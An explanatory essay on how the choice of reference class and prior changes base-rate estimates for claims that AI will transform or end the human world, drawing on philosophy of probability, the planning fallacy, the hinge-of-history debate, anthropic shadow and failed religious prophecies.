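# Choosing a reference class for claims that AI will transform or end the human world

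## What a reference class is and why the choice matters for claims about AI

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The frequency of the outcome within that set is its base rate. Insurers use base rates routinely. People who argue about artificial intelligence also use them, usually when someone claims that AI is about to remake or destroy civilisation and a listener asks how often similar claims have been right. The answer depends on which past claims are counted as similar.

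An epochal claim is a claim that an event now near will permanently transform or end the human world. One example is the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with expertise in forecasting) estimated the probability of this outcome and tried to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the median AI expert ended at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, but argues that neither estimate is reliable.

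Someone judging the claim that AI will transform or end the human world can compare it with at least three kinds of past claims. The first is religious prophecies of the end, none of which has come true so far, though nobody would be left to count one that had. The second is forecasts of how a technology will change society, some of which came true at least in part. The third is expert warnings about new weapons and hazards, which include both false alarms and real dangers. A fourth option is to ignore past claimants and ask how often a measured trend that has held for decades continues. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prophecies suggest a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the expert warnings 1 in 5. Choosing one of these classes over the other would then change the estimate by a factor of 200 before anyone had considered any facts about AI.

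### One driver, several accident rates

Car insurance shows the same thing on a small scale. An insurer who wants to price a policy for a new customer can start from all drivers in her city and then refine the class by her age or her type of car. Say that she is 23, drives a small hatchback, and that the insurer's records look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Reference class | Drivers | Drivers with an accident last year | Base rate |
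|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers in her city | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| City drivers under 25 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 9% |
| City drivers of her model of car | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| City drivers under 25 with her model of car | 40 | 2 | 5% |

All four rates are correct, and she belongs to all four classes. The last looks best because it matches her on both counts, but two accidents among 40 drivers are consistent with a true rate of anything from under 1% to about 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Narrowing the class makes its members more like her but leaves less data. If the insurer also adds her street, her eyesight and the hours at which she drives, the class soon contains only her, leaving no record from which to calculate a rate.

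*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that accident estimates might in practice vary by about 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. An insurer also has thousands of customers, so an estimate that is too high for one driver can offset another that is too low.

### The reference class problem

The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing about the case determines which class to use. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), where he observed that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Suppose, he wrote, that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both statistics could be true, but for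 a consumptive Englishman the first is a reason to stay at home and the second is a reason to go.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Venn's patient, that means using records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, which is sensible if such records exist. But the rule doesn't always pick out one class. Drivers under 25 and drivers of a certain hatchback are each a narrower group than all drivers, and neither group contains the other. The rule also needs a threshold for "reliable", and people can disagree about whether data on 40 drivers meet it.

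A reference class would settle the argument if it had no relevant subdivisions, so that however one split it, by age or car or star sign, each part showed the same frequency as the whole. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) explains that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data, because the condition covers every possible way of splitting the cases. According to the paper, when a system makes a great many predictions at once, statistical tools can keep the problem small across the whole batch, but they cannot solve it for an individual case such as the claim that AI will end the world.

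It is tempting to think that all this troubles only those who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main interpretations inherit it:

- The classical interpretation counts equally possible outcomes, and the count changes with the way one divides up the outcomes.
- On the logical interpretation, probability is the support that evidence lends to a conclusion, so the number depends on which statement of the evidence one uses.
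- The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. Somebody still has to decide which features belong to the set-up.
- For subjectivists a probability is a person's degree of belief. If they add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

A subjectivist can avoid the reference class problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Hájek calls this a "no-theory" theory because it doesn't make clear why anyone should let the resulting probabilities guide their actions. He proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion, such as the chance of an accident given that the driver is under 25, or given that she owns a hatchback. On this view, she has no single true probability of an accident beyond these conditional ones. But the insurer still has to choose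 a condition before setting a price.

This matters for arguments about AI because people often present their estimate as a personal credence, as if that exempted it from the dispute over reference classes. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) accepts Hájek's result and rejects this exemption, because calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open the main question of which objective considerations should constrain that belief.

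Political forecasters face this problem too. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on superforecasters, on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or, more narrowly, a forced currency conversion. Tetlock found this encouraging because it meant that even an event that looks unique can be compared with others. A sceptic could object that nothing in the Greek case showed which comparisons were the right ones.

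### Inside view and outside view

Psychologists came to reference classes through a more practical problem. In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, how other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up. None of the others he could recall had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated the present team slightly below average. Yet moments earlier, his own estimate had been as short as everyone else's. The team dropped the subject, kept working and finished about eight years later.

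Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to separate two ways of forecasting. An inside view is an estimate built from the details and causes of the particular case, such as the plan, the people and the steps still to do. An outside view is an estimate taken from the frequency in a reference class, setting those details aside. They argued that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios come out too optimistic. (Writers on AI now stretch "outside view" to cover expert surveys, trend lines and a general distrust of strange ideas. The evidence for reference classes doesn't automatically carry over to any of those.)

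The story is weak evidence. The expert was working from memory, and a single project can fall within a predicted range by luck. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the forecast's accuracy a fluke and made the more modest claim that a well-chosen reference class gets a forecast roughly right.

Controlled studies give better support. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their own forecast. They also gave a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and about half missed that date too. The averages slightly understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

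*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on this literature, reports two further results. In one study, one group described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group gave only a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished three days before Christmas, so the group with the more detailed plans made the worse forecast. In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had also finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, so they knew the base rate but had not used it in their forecast.

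Buehler and his colleagues asked some subjects to think aloud while forecasting when they would finish a task. The subjects mostly described how the work would go and said little about earlier work. When they explained past delays, they tended to blame outside causes that need not recur. The researchers also suggest that people may find it hard to tell which past tasks are similar enough to count, which is the reference class problem. In one experiment, they told subjects to connect relevant past experiences to their current forecast, and the optimistic bias disappeared.

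The same experiments also give the inside view some support. Students who forecast a later date for their thesis tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and result, so the forecasts helped predict who would be slow even though most students were too optimistic. Observers predicting how long someone else would need made more use of that person's past record, but they expected the work to take longer than it did, so an outside view can also be biased, in this case towards pessimism.

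### Flyvbjerg's construction projects

In 2003 Lovallo and Kahneman turned the idea into a procedure for managers, which *The outside view* describes. The planner selects a class of past projects and looks at how they turned out. The planner then guesses where the new project falls within that range of outcomes and judges how well such guesses have predicted results. Finally, the planner moves the guess towards the class average, and moves it further the less reliable such guesses are. If the class average for the curriculum team is 8.5 years, the team's guess is two years and the correlation between guesses and outcomes is a weak 0.2, the corrected forecast is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years. With a perfect correlation, the forecast would stay at two years. Lovallo and Kahneman admitted that choosing the class "involves both art and science".

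Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large public projects, applied the method to construction, where forecasts were often wrong. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Reference class forecasting grew out of a study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues of errors in demand forecasts for public works, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, which drew on 70 years of transport cost data. Lovallo says in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that the United Kingdom now requires transport projects to use a reference class.

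In a hypothetical set of 50 finished tram lines, 25 overran their budgets by 30% or more and ten by 60% or more. Based on those records, a city with a new line budgeted at £100 million would set aside £130 million for an even chance of covering the cost, or £160 million for a four-in-five chance. It can do this without predicting what will go wrong, such as a strike or the discovery of a buried gas main.

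A forecaster can use a reference class without knowing why past planners erred, which is disputed. Flyvbjerg (2013), in a comment first printed in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, objected that Lovallo and Kahneman underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A record of overruns corrects for both wishful thinking and deliberate distortion, provided that the new forecaster is about as hopeful and honest as the earlier ones. The same condition applies to discounting a claim about AI because people who made earlier claims exaggerated.

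Tram lines suit the method because there are many of them, they resemble one another, and they are finished, so each has a final cost recorded beside the original estimate. Student essays have the same advantages. Epochal claims have few of them, because the cases differ widely, many have not reached their predicted dates, and people dispute how some of the others turned out. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that extinction from AI has no reference class, though it concedes that the difference from other events is one of degree. People also dispute whether the method works for events without precedent.

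Estimating a base rate for a claim about AI has to follow a certain order. The first step is to specify what is supposed to happen and by when, and to decide whether to count past claims or past events, since the two counts can give very different numbers. The next step is to collect records for each candidate class (prophecies, technology forecasts, expert warnings and trends). It is then possible to argue about which class fits best and to check the answer against forecasts about AI that have already come due. The last step is to combine several classes into one estimate.

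## Fixing the claim and turning past cases into a probability

"AI will change everything" has no base rate, because nobody could tell afterwards whether it had come true. To count similar cases, one needs a claim with an outcome, a date and a test that both sides would accept. Here are three:

- By 2070, AI will have killed every human being.
- By 2070, AI systems will control more of the world's wealth than people do.
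- By 2070, AI will have made the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now.

Any of these could be epochal if the change were permanent, but one could come true without the others. A set of past cases that helps with one may contain nothing about another. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for AI that surpasses people in general ability, and noted which outcomes each class can inform:

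| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources | Transformation of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supernovae and other known threats | Yes | No | No |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Yes, of other species | Yes | No |
| Governments and corporations | No | Yes | No |
| Earlier major inventions | Yes | No | Yes |

Governments are a useful comparison for worries about AI taking over resources, because the share of an economy that a government spends is easy to look up, but they don't help with extinction. No earlier invention has wiped out humanity, while a few, such as the steam engine, have transformed society. Past inventions therefore support very different estimates for the two outcomes. Someone who cites the lack of world-ending inventions to dismiss faster growth, or the steam engine to predict extinction, is using evidence about the wrong outcome.

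The date matters because some risks recur and others come with a single event. Asteroids threaten the Earth every year, so their risk has a natural yearly rate. For an invention, it can make more sense to ask how likely it is ever to cause a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff estimates risks over ten years, over fifty years and per event, and warns that the last will usually be the highest. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9% over 50 years and 9.5% over a century, so two people may agree even if one quotes "one in a thousand" for a year and the other "one in ten" for a century.

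The test is hardest to fix for claims of transformation. Freitas-Groff admits that he decided subjectively which past inventions had looked important and which had turned out to be transformative. Warnings of the form "this will happen unless we act" raise a similar difficulty. If people act and nothing happens, one person will count the warning as a false alarm and another will count it as a success. Whoever counts the cases should choose a rule for such warnings before looking at the results.

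### Counting claims and counting events

Two rates are relevant to a claim with a clear outcome and date, such as "a catastrophe will end civilisation within ten years". The claim success rate is the share of similar past claims that came true. The event rate is how often such catastrophes happen per decade, whether or not anyone predicted them. People who mock failed prophets usually cite the claim success rate as if it showed how dangerous the world is.

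Bayes' theorem connects the two. Write E for the catastrophe happening in a given decade and A for somebody having announced it:

P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) / [P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E)]

The claim success rate estimates the left-hand side, the probability of a catastrophe given an announcement. P(E) is the event rate. The announcers affect the result only through the likelihood ratio, P(A | E) / P(A | not E), which is how many times more probable an announcement is when the catastrophe is coming than when it isn't. The theorem is easier to use with odds, because the odds of a catastrophe after the announcement equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

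Suppose people announce the end equally often whether or not it is near. Then P(A | E) equals P(A | not E), so the terms cancel and P(E | A) = P(E). A new announcement therefore gives no reason to adjust the event rate.

An invented example shows how this affects a track record. Out of 10,000 decades, ten contain a catastrophe. One group of prophets announces the end in nine decades out of ten, regardless of the danger. A group of better forecasters also predicts nine of the ten catastrophes, but raises a false alarm in only one in ten of the decades without a catastrophe.

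| | Catastrophes announced | False alarms | Share of announcements that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophets | 9 of 10 | 8,991 of 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Better forecasters | 9 of 10 | 999 of 9,990 | 0.9% |

The prophets are right once in a thousand announcements because that is how often catastrophes happen. Anyone else whose announcements ignored the danger would be right equally often. The better forecasters are also wrong more than 99% of the time, but a catastrophe is about nine times more probable than usual when they announce one. We should therefore expect a low claim success rate from anyone who announces rare events, whether or not they forecast well. Telling the groups apart requires knowing how often they kept quiet, which lists of failed predictions leave out.

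A record of false alarms is a reason to distrust the next alarm, but it doesn't show that the event is impossible. People whose smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast may reasonably ignore it, but they should still keep their fire insurance.

Every decade that passes without a catastrophe provides some evidence that catastrophes are rare. Because this evidence comes from the decade itself, fifty failed predictions about the same decade still provide only one decade's worth of evidence.

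Likelihood ratios can also differ between kinds of announcers. An astronomer who has tracked an asteroid towards the Earth would seldom announce an impact if none were coming. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay answering people who dismiss AI researchers as "doomsday prophets", counts warnings with wide expert support separately from religious ones for a similar reason. Separating them is legitimate, but it doesn't show that experts have a high likelihood ratio. That would require a record of their false alarms, their correct warnings and the dangers they missed.

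### Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

A sceptic who has discredited the people making the claim still needs to estimate how often the event happens. The raw frequency of human extinction is zero, which some people mistakenly treat as its probability. By the same reasoning, a new bridge that hasn't yet collapsed would have no chance of collapsing. A prior probability of exactly zero also stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by it.

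Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule treats the true rate, p, as unknown and gives every value between 0 and 1 equal weight before the first trial. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n, which favours low values of p. The average value of p after the run is

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2),

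with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The Jeffreys version starts with more weight on rates near 0 and near 1, on the ground that many things either almost always happen or almost never do. It gives (s + 0.5)/(n + 1), roughly half of Laplace's answer when there have been no successes.

| Trials, all failures | Rule of succession | Jeffreys version | Rate that the record makes implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
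| 10 | 1 in 12 (8.3%) | 1 in 22 (4.5%) | above 37% |
| 200 | 1 in 202 (0.50%) | 1 in 402 (0.25%) | above 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 (0.05%) | 1 in 4,002 (0.025%) | above 0.23% |

The last column shows the highest true rate at which that many failures in a row would still have at least a 1% chance, a check Freitas-Groff also applies. The check needs no prior assumption about how likely different rates are. Ten failures rule out little, since they would be consistent with a true rate of 30%.

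When there have been no successes, the 1 or the 0.5 in the numerator comes entirely from the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys version to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction. His results range from 0.61% to 6.33% across counts by single invention and by category, and he concedes that they depend heavily on the starting assumption.

They also depend on what counts as a trial. Suppose that over 2,000 years ten religious movements made a total of 200 predictions of the end, all wrong, and that a new movement now predicts the end within 50 years. If each prediction is a trial, the rule of succession gives the new one a probability of 1 in 202, or 0.5%. If each movement is a trial, it gives 1 in 12, or 8.3%. If each year is a trial, it gives 1 in 2,002 for next year alone. Under the same rule, the probability of at least one success in the next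 m trials after n failures is m/(n + m + 1), so the probability for the whole 50 years is 50/2,051, or 2.4%. The same history therefore gives three answers for the new prediction, and the highest is about 17 times the lowest.

Counting by claim overstates the evidence if the claims depend on each other. When a movement recalculates its date five times from the same verse, its five failures mostly test one reading of that verse. Counting by movement avoids this repetition but requires deciding whether a breakaway sect is a new movement. It also leaves so few trials that the starting assumption largely determines the result. Before any trials, the rule of succession gives one chance in two, which few people would grant to an untested prophecy of the end. The 8.3% it gives after ten failures still reflects that high starting probability.

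Counting by time avoids most of this. The choice of time unit barely matters, since using decades instead of years gives 5/206, again 2.4%. But a count by time estimates the event rate, so it is the right figure for the new movement only if the movement's announcement carries no information. It also requires a start date, and the choice of date mattered a great deal in an argument among philosophers about the present century.

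### Is this the most influential century?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries will be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. William MacAskill, also a philosopher, doubted this on grounds close to a base rate. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he defined a time as more influential if a given amount of resources, spent directly rather than invested, would do more for the long-run future. He then asked how probable it was, before looking at any evidence, that this century is the most influential.

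His calculation spread the probability evenly over all the centuries that civilisation might have. Stars will keep forming for about a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of centuries is at least a million, so each century has a prior of 1 in 1 million. Considering only the first tenth of that span, since early centuries may matter more, raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

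Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. MacAskill noted that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. He doubted that informal arguments about AI or engineered viruses could be thousands of times stronger evidence than a good trial.

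He also estimated the ratio directly. If this were the most influential century, people would certainly have evidence that seemed to show it. He guessed that they would have such evidence about 1% of the time even if it weren't, and he thought this was conservative because the Reformation, the start of industrialisation and the world wars must have seemed momentous too. The ratio is then at most 100, which raises a probability of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he described it as made-up and unstable.

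The 1% is a false alarm rate, so this part of the argument has the same form as the one about prophets. MacAskill (2020) illustrates it with a pack of cards in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* Any order of 52 cards is extremely improbable, yet an ordinary-looking one surprises nobody. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, we suspect that the dealer didn't shuffle them. MacAskill argues that someone who concludes that their own lifetime is the pivot of all history should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning, because bias produces that conclusion so easily.

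In this later version he counts people instead of centuries, so the claim becomes that we are among the million most influential people ever, in a civilisation that will go on to settle other star systems. He assumes that, before considering any evidence, a person should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of the claim is 1 in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are, it is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 million.

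#### Toby Ord's reply

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, replied in the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that the result depended mostly on the even spread. He preferred to consider a pivotal event, such as extinction or the permanent lock-in of one set of values. Such an event rules out later ones, so its probability should be higher in early centuries than in late ones. If its chance per century is constant but unknown, the rule of succession applies. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of the event this century is 1 in 2,002, or 1 in 4,002 on the Jeffreys version.

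Ord then measured history in human lives instead, which he thought was better because a century with billions of people offers more chances for something decisive to happen than one with a few thousand. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. By that measure, the coming century is about a twentieth as long as all of history so far, and the prior probability rises to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior.

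Someone who isn't sure which prior is right, and gives equal weight to 1 in 20 and 1 in 100,000, ends up at about 2.5%. Ord concluded that MacAskill's argument works only for a person firmly committed to an even spread. MacAskill accepted a strong case for counting people instead of centuries but had several objections to the rule of succession.

MacAskill objected that the rule goes wrong for superlatives. Under it, the first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. Ord agreed, and said he would not use the rule where the total population is known. MacAskill also pointed out that if exactly three people will ever live, the rule's probabilities that each is the most influential are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential.

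Another objection was that the prior depends on the starting date. With rounded figures, counting from the first farming (100 centuries ago) gives 1 in 102, and counting from the first mammals (2 million centuries ago) gives about 1 in 2 million. An earlier start can therefore make Ord's prior as low as MacAskill's. One commenter replied that counting people instead of centuries reduces the problem, because early populations were so small that including them adds little to the total. The starting date also matters in the priors for AI by the researcher Tom Davidson, who adapted the same rule.

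MacAskill also worried that the rule would assign the same probability to a lock-in of Kantian values, of fascist values and of every other kind, and that these probabilities would add up to make some lock-in nearly certain. In response, Ord proposed first estimating how long it would take for the particular event to have an even chance of happening, then using the rule only to update that estimate as time passes. This is sensible, but the starting estimate has to come from somewhere other than the rule.

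Another commenter objected that if the rule's starting assumptions were right, the pivotal event should already have happened, because the chance of 2,000 centuries passing without it was only 1 in 2,001. Ord accepted that this "reflects poorly on the prior". He also accepted that if one began with several priors, including some that favour very low rates, the long wait would shift weight towards those and could remove most of his own prior's effect.

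After this exchange, neither number is reliable. But as MacAskill noticed, he and Ord were estimating different things. MacAskill wanted the probability that ours is the most influential time of all, and Ord wanted the probability that a decisive event happens this century. An epochal claim about AI is about an event, so Ord's question is the relevant one, even if his 5% is doubtful.

#### Andreas Mogensen's reply

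Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that MacAskill's definition describes a different claim from Parfit's. The definition includes a civilisation that spreads to the stars, so the claim would be false if humanity went extinct soon. But Parfit had called our time decisive because humanity might not survive it.

Mogensen suggested replacing "a vast number of people will live" with "the expected number is vast", which someone who fears extinction can accept. MacAskill's calculation then fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion follow. Dividing a million by the average future population gives a prior of about 1 in a million trillion, but the correct method is to find the probability in each case first and then average the results.

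If the present generation is the last, anyone in it has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. Multiplying by the 10% chance that it is the last gives 1 in 77,000, and the possibility of a long future adds almost nothing to that. In Mogensen's notation, where N is the number of people from now on, in millions, the prior is E(1/N) rather than 1/E(N). This is at least 13 orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lower figure.

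Nearly all of that 1 in 77,000 comes from the case where humanity dies out, so it gives little support to the idea that people alive today can steer a galactic civilisation. But it does show that MacAskill's tiny prior is no reason to think extinction unlikely, since he reached it by assuming a long future.

The low prior can even be used to argue that extinction is more likely. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examined the argument that, because we are so unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever exist, we should become more confident that our species won't outlast the present era. As Harris puts it in *Summary*, either extinction is very likely or we can't do much about the risk. Mogensen thinks the argument can be resisted, but it starts from the same improbability that MacAskill uses to calm people down.

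#### What each prior implies

The table below applies MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 to every prior in the dispute. He proposed that ratio for his own claim, so using it for the others is only an illustration.

| Prior | Claim | Before the evidence | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, first tenth of civilisation | This is the most influential century | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
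| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people | We are among the million most influential people | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% |
| Mogensen, 10% chance of extinction | We are among the million most influential people from now on | 1 in 77,000 | 0.13% |
| Ord, counting centuries | A pivotal event happens this century | 1 in 2,002 | 4.8% |
| Ord, counting people | A pivotal event happens this century | 1 in 20 | 84% |

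From the same evidence, one person ends up almost certain that the claim is false and another fairly confident that it is true. Even Ord's two rows, which concern the same event and use the same rule, differ by a factor of nearly 18 because one is based on a count of centuries and the other on a count of people.

MacAskill's second argument did not need a prior. He thought influence had grown over time as people learned more. Someone in 1600 knew nothing of expected value or the risks of new technology, and would have done better to leave their money to us. If the trend continues, later generations will be more influential than ours. Mogensen answered that this makes us the most influential people so far, which is also very improbable under the random-draw assumption. He added that the result depends on a blurred line between spending and investing. For instance, MacAskill counts recruiting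 more altruists as investing but seems to count changing a society's values as spending.

MacAskill has since moved towards the view he criticised. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing outside-view and inside-view reasoning, and thought people who reasoned from causes had done better on Covid, solar power and progress in AI. He regretted not having made the comparison formally, and acknowledged that superforecasters tend not to share his new views. Apart from track records, he argued that this period is unusual because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. These claims concern the strength of the evidence and do not resolve the dispute about the prior.

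### Predictions that only a failure would leave on record

Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, but a correct one would have left nobody to record it. *Memetic Judo #1* uses this bias, called observer selection, to argue that these failed predictions are weak evidence against the next warning.

The same worry applies to the event rate. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that the historical record systematically understates the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers. An earlier article by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), went further. It argued that if observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long can't even rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years, because any observers would find that their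 own planet had survived.

Thomas disagrees. Suppose that a supervolcano kills everyone either in half of all centuries or in one century in a thousand, and that a woman alive after ten centuries wants to know which. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 1 in 1,024 at the high rate and 99% at the low one, so survival seems to favour the low rate by a factor of about 1,000. The objection is that she could not have found a fatal eruption in her past at either rate. Thomas accepts that the absence of fatal eruptions adds nothing once she knows she is alive in the tenth century. But he argues that being alive then is itself evidence for the low rate, because it is far more probable if the rate is low.

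Thomas compares this with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only big fish is little evidence of how many small ones are in the pond. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. In both cases the net could not have caught a small one. Thomas argues that what the observer can conclude depends on everything she knows, not just on whether she could have seen something different.

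For eruptions that are only sometimes fatal, he finds two effects that cancel out. Surviving worlds have had fewer eruptions on average than the true rate would suggest, so their records understate the risk. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, so the observed frequency remains a fair estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively.

The centuries humanity has survived count as ordinary trials in estimating the extinction rate if Thomas is right, and count for less if Ćirković and colleagues are right. Observer selection is not positive evidence that extinction is likely on either view. At most, it weakens the evidence that our survival provides for a low extinction rate.

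It does leave a lasting gap in the record of claims. Calculating a likelihood ratio for people who predict extinction requires knowing how often such predictions come before an actual extinction, and no human could collect those cases.

However, observer selection applies only to predictions of events that nobody would survive, and most failed prophecies weren't of that kind. A returning messiah, a kingdom of the righteous on Earth, a flood that spared the faithful or a war that killed nine people in ten would have left witnesses with every reason to record it. The same is true of a machine that abolished work or transformed society, so the failures of all these predictions count in full.

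## Religious prophecies and failed predictions of the end

In 2010, a pseudonymous blogger used the record of failed prophecies to dismiss forecasts of superhuman AI. Many of the blogger's readers expected a "singularity", a point at which self-improving machines would change the world beyond recognition. The blogger put this expectation in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. The blogger gave the same rate to beliefs in nearly all-powerful beings. Readers who disagreed could name a class in which superhuman AI was likely, or explain why the outside view fails for this kind of question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, answered that people can pick a class to suit their conclusion.

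Other readers objected that new worlds had arrived, with farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. These examples show that the rate of such events isn't zero, but the blogger was giving the rate at which claims about them come true. The Industrial Revolution raises that rate only if somebody predicted it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a sceptical essay about technological doom, finds that in the 1770s only a few intellectuals had begun to see how important technical progress would be.

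In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) compares most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to an imagined prophecy. A man says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. He says that if people prepare, they will have heaven on Earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy, but otherwise they will all die, or worse. Briggs thinks the AI arguments have the same form, and he gives them almost no weight because every past claim of that form has been wrong. A survey of experts who share the belief wouldn't move him much either, because deferring to the equivalent experts on earlier prophecies would have misled him.

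### Which predictions belong in the class

Published lists of dated predictions offer a starting point for counting these prophecies. The best known list has more than 200 entries going back to the first century. Most come from Christianity and related religions, and their makers usually expected to live to see the event. Edgar Whisenant, a NASA engineer, used the Bible and numerology to predict that the faithful would rise to heaven in September 1988. The radio preacher Harold Camping suggested September 1994 and later announced May 21, 2011, with the end of the world to follow in October.

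People can easily agree that none of the predictions came true, but not on how many were made. The lists tend to include predictions with an exact date and a well-known author, so they leave out most local preachers and everyone who said only that the end was near. If the true total were 2,000 instead of 200, the success rate would still be zero, but the rule-of-succession estimate would fall from 1 in 202 to 1 in 2,002.

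The predictions also depend on one another, since many reinterpret the same few books. One commenter asked Briggs how many independent messianic claims there are. The commenter named Christianity and Judaism, but argued that most religions have heroes rather than a hidden god who is about to return. If each religious tradition counts as one trial, the class might have only two members. The rule of succession would then give the next claim a 1 in 4 chance of being true, mostly because of the rule's starting assumption.

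A shared culture could also explain why AI claims sound religious. Briggs later wrote that people from cultures shaped by Judaism and Christianity may use a messianic story to express their hopes and fears about AI. He remained sceptical of the messianic claims, but he warned against concluding that there was no need to worry about AI. If so, a person from such a culture might describe a real danger in the same language as an imaginary one.

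Not every sceptic accepts religious prophecies as the reference class. Palladium treats religious movements as a poor match for modern fears, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, while modern pessimists expect technology to destroy civilisation. It does find that belief in a coming apocalypse affects believers in much the same way in both cases. Its own class consists of fears about technology, such as nuclear war and overpopulation, many of which began with expert warnings rather than scripture.

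### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, predicted that Christ would return before March 21, 1844. He based this on a verse in the Book of Daniel, which says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He read each day as a year and counted from 457 BC, his date for a Persian decree about rebuilding Jerusalem. Estimates of his following usually start at about 50,000 people.

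When March 21 passed, Miller moved the date to April 18. After that passed too, a follower named Samuel Snow calculated a new date, October 22, and the movement adopted it with great excitement. Some farmers left their crops in the fields. The day became known as the Great Disappointment.

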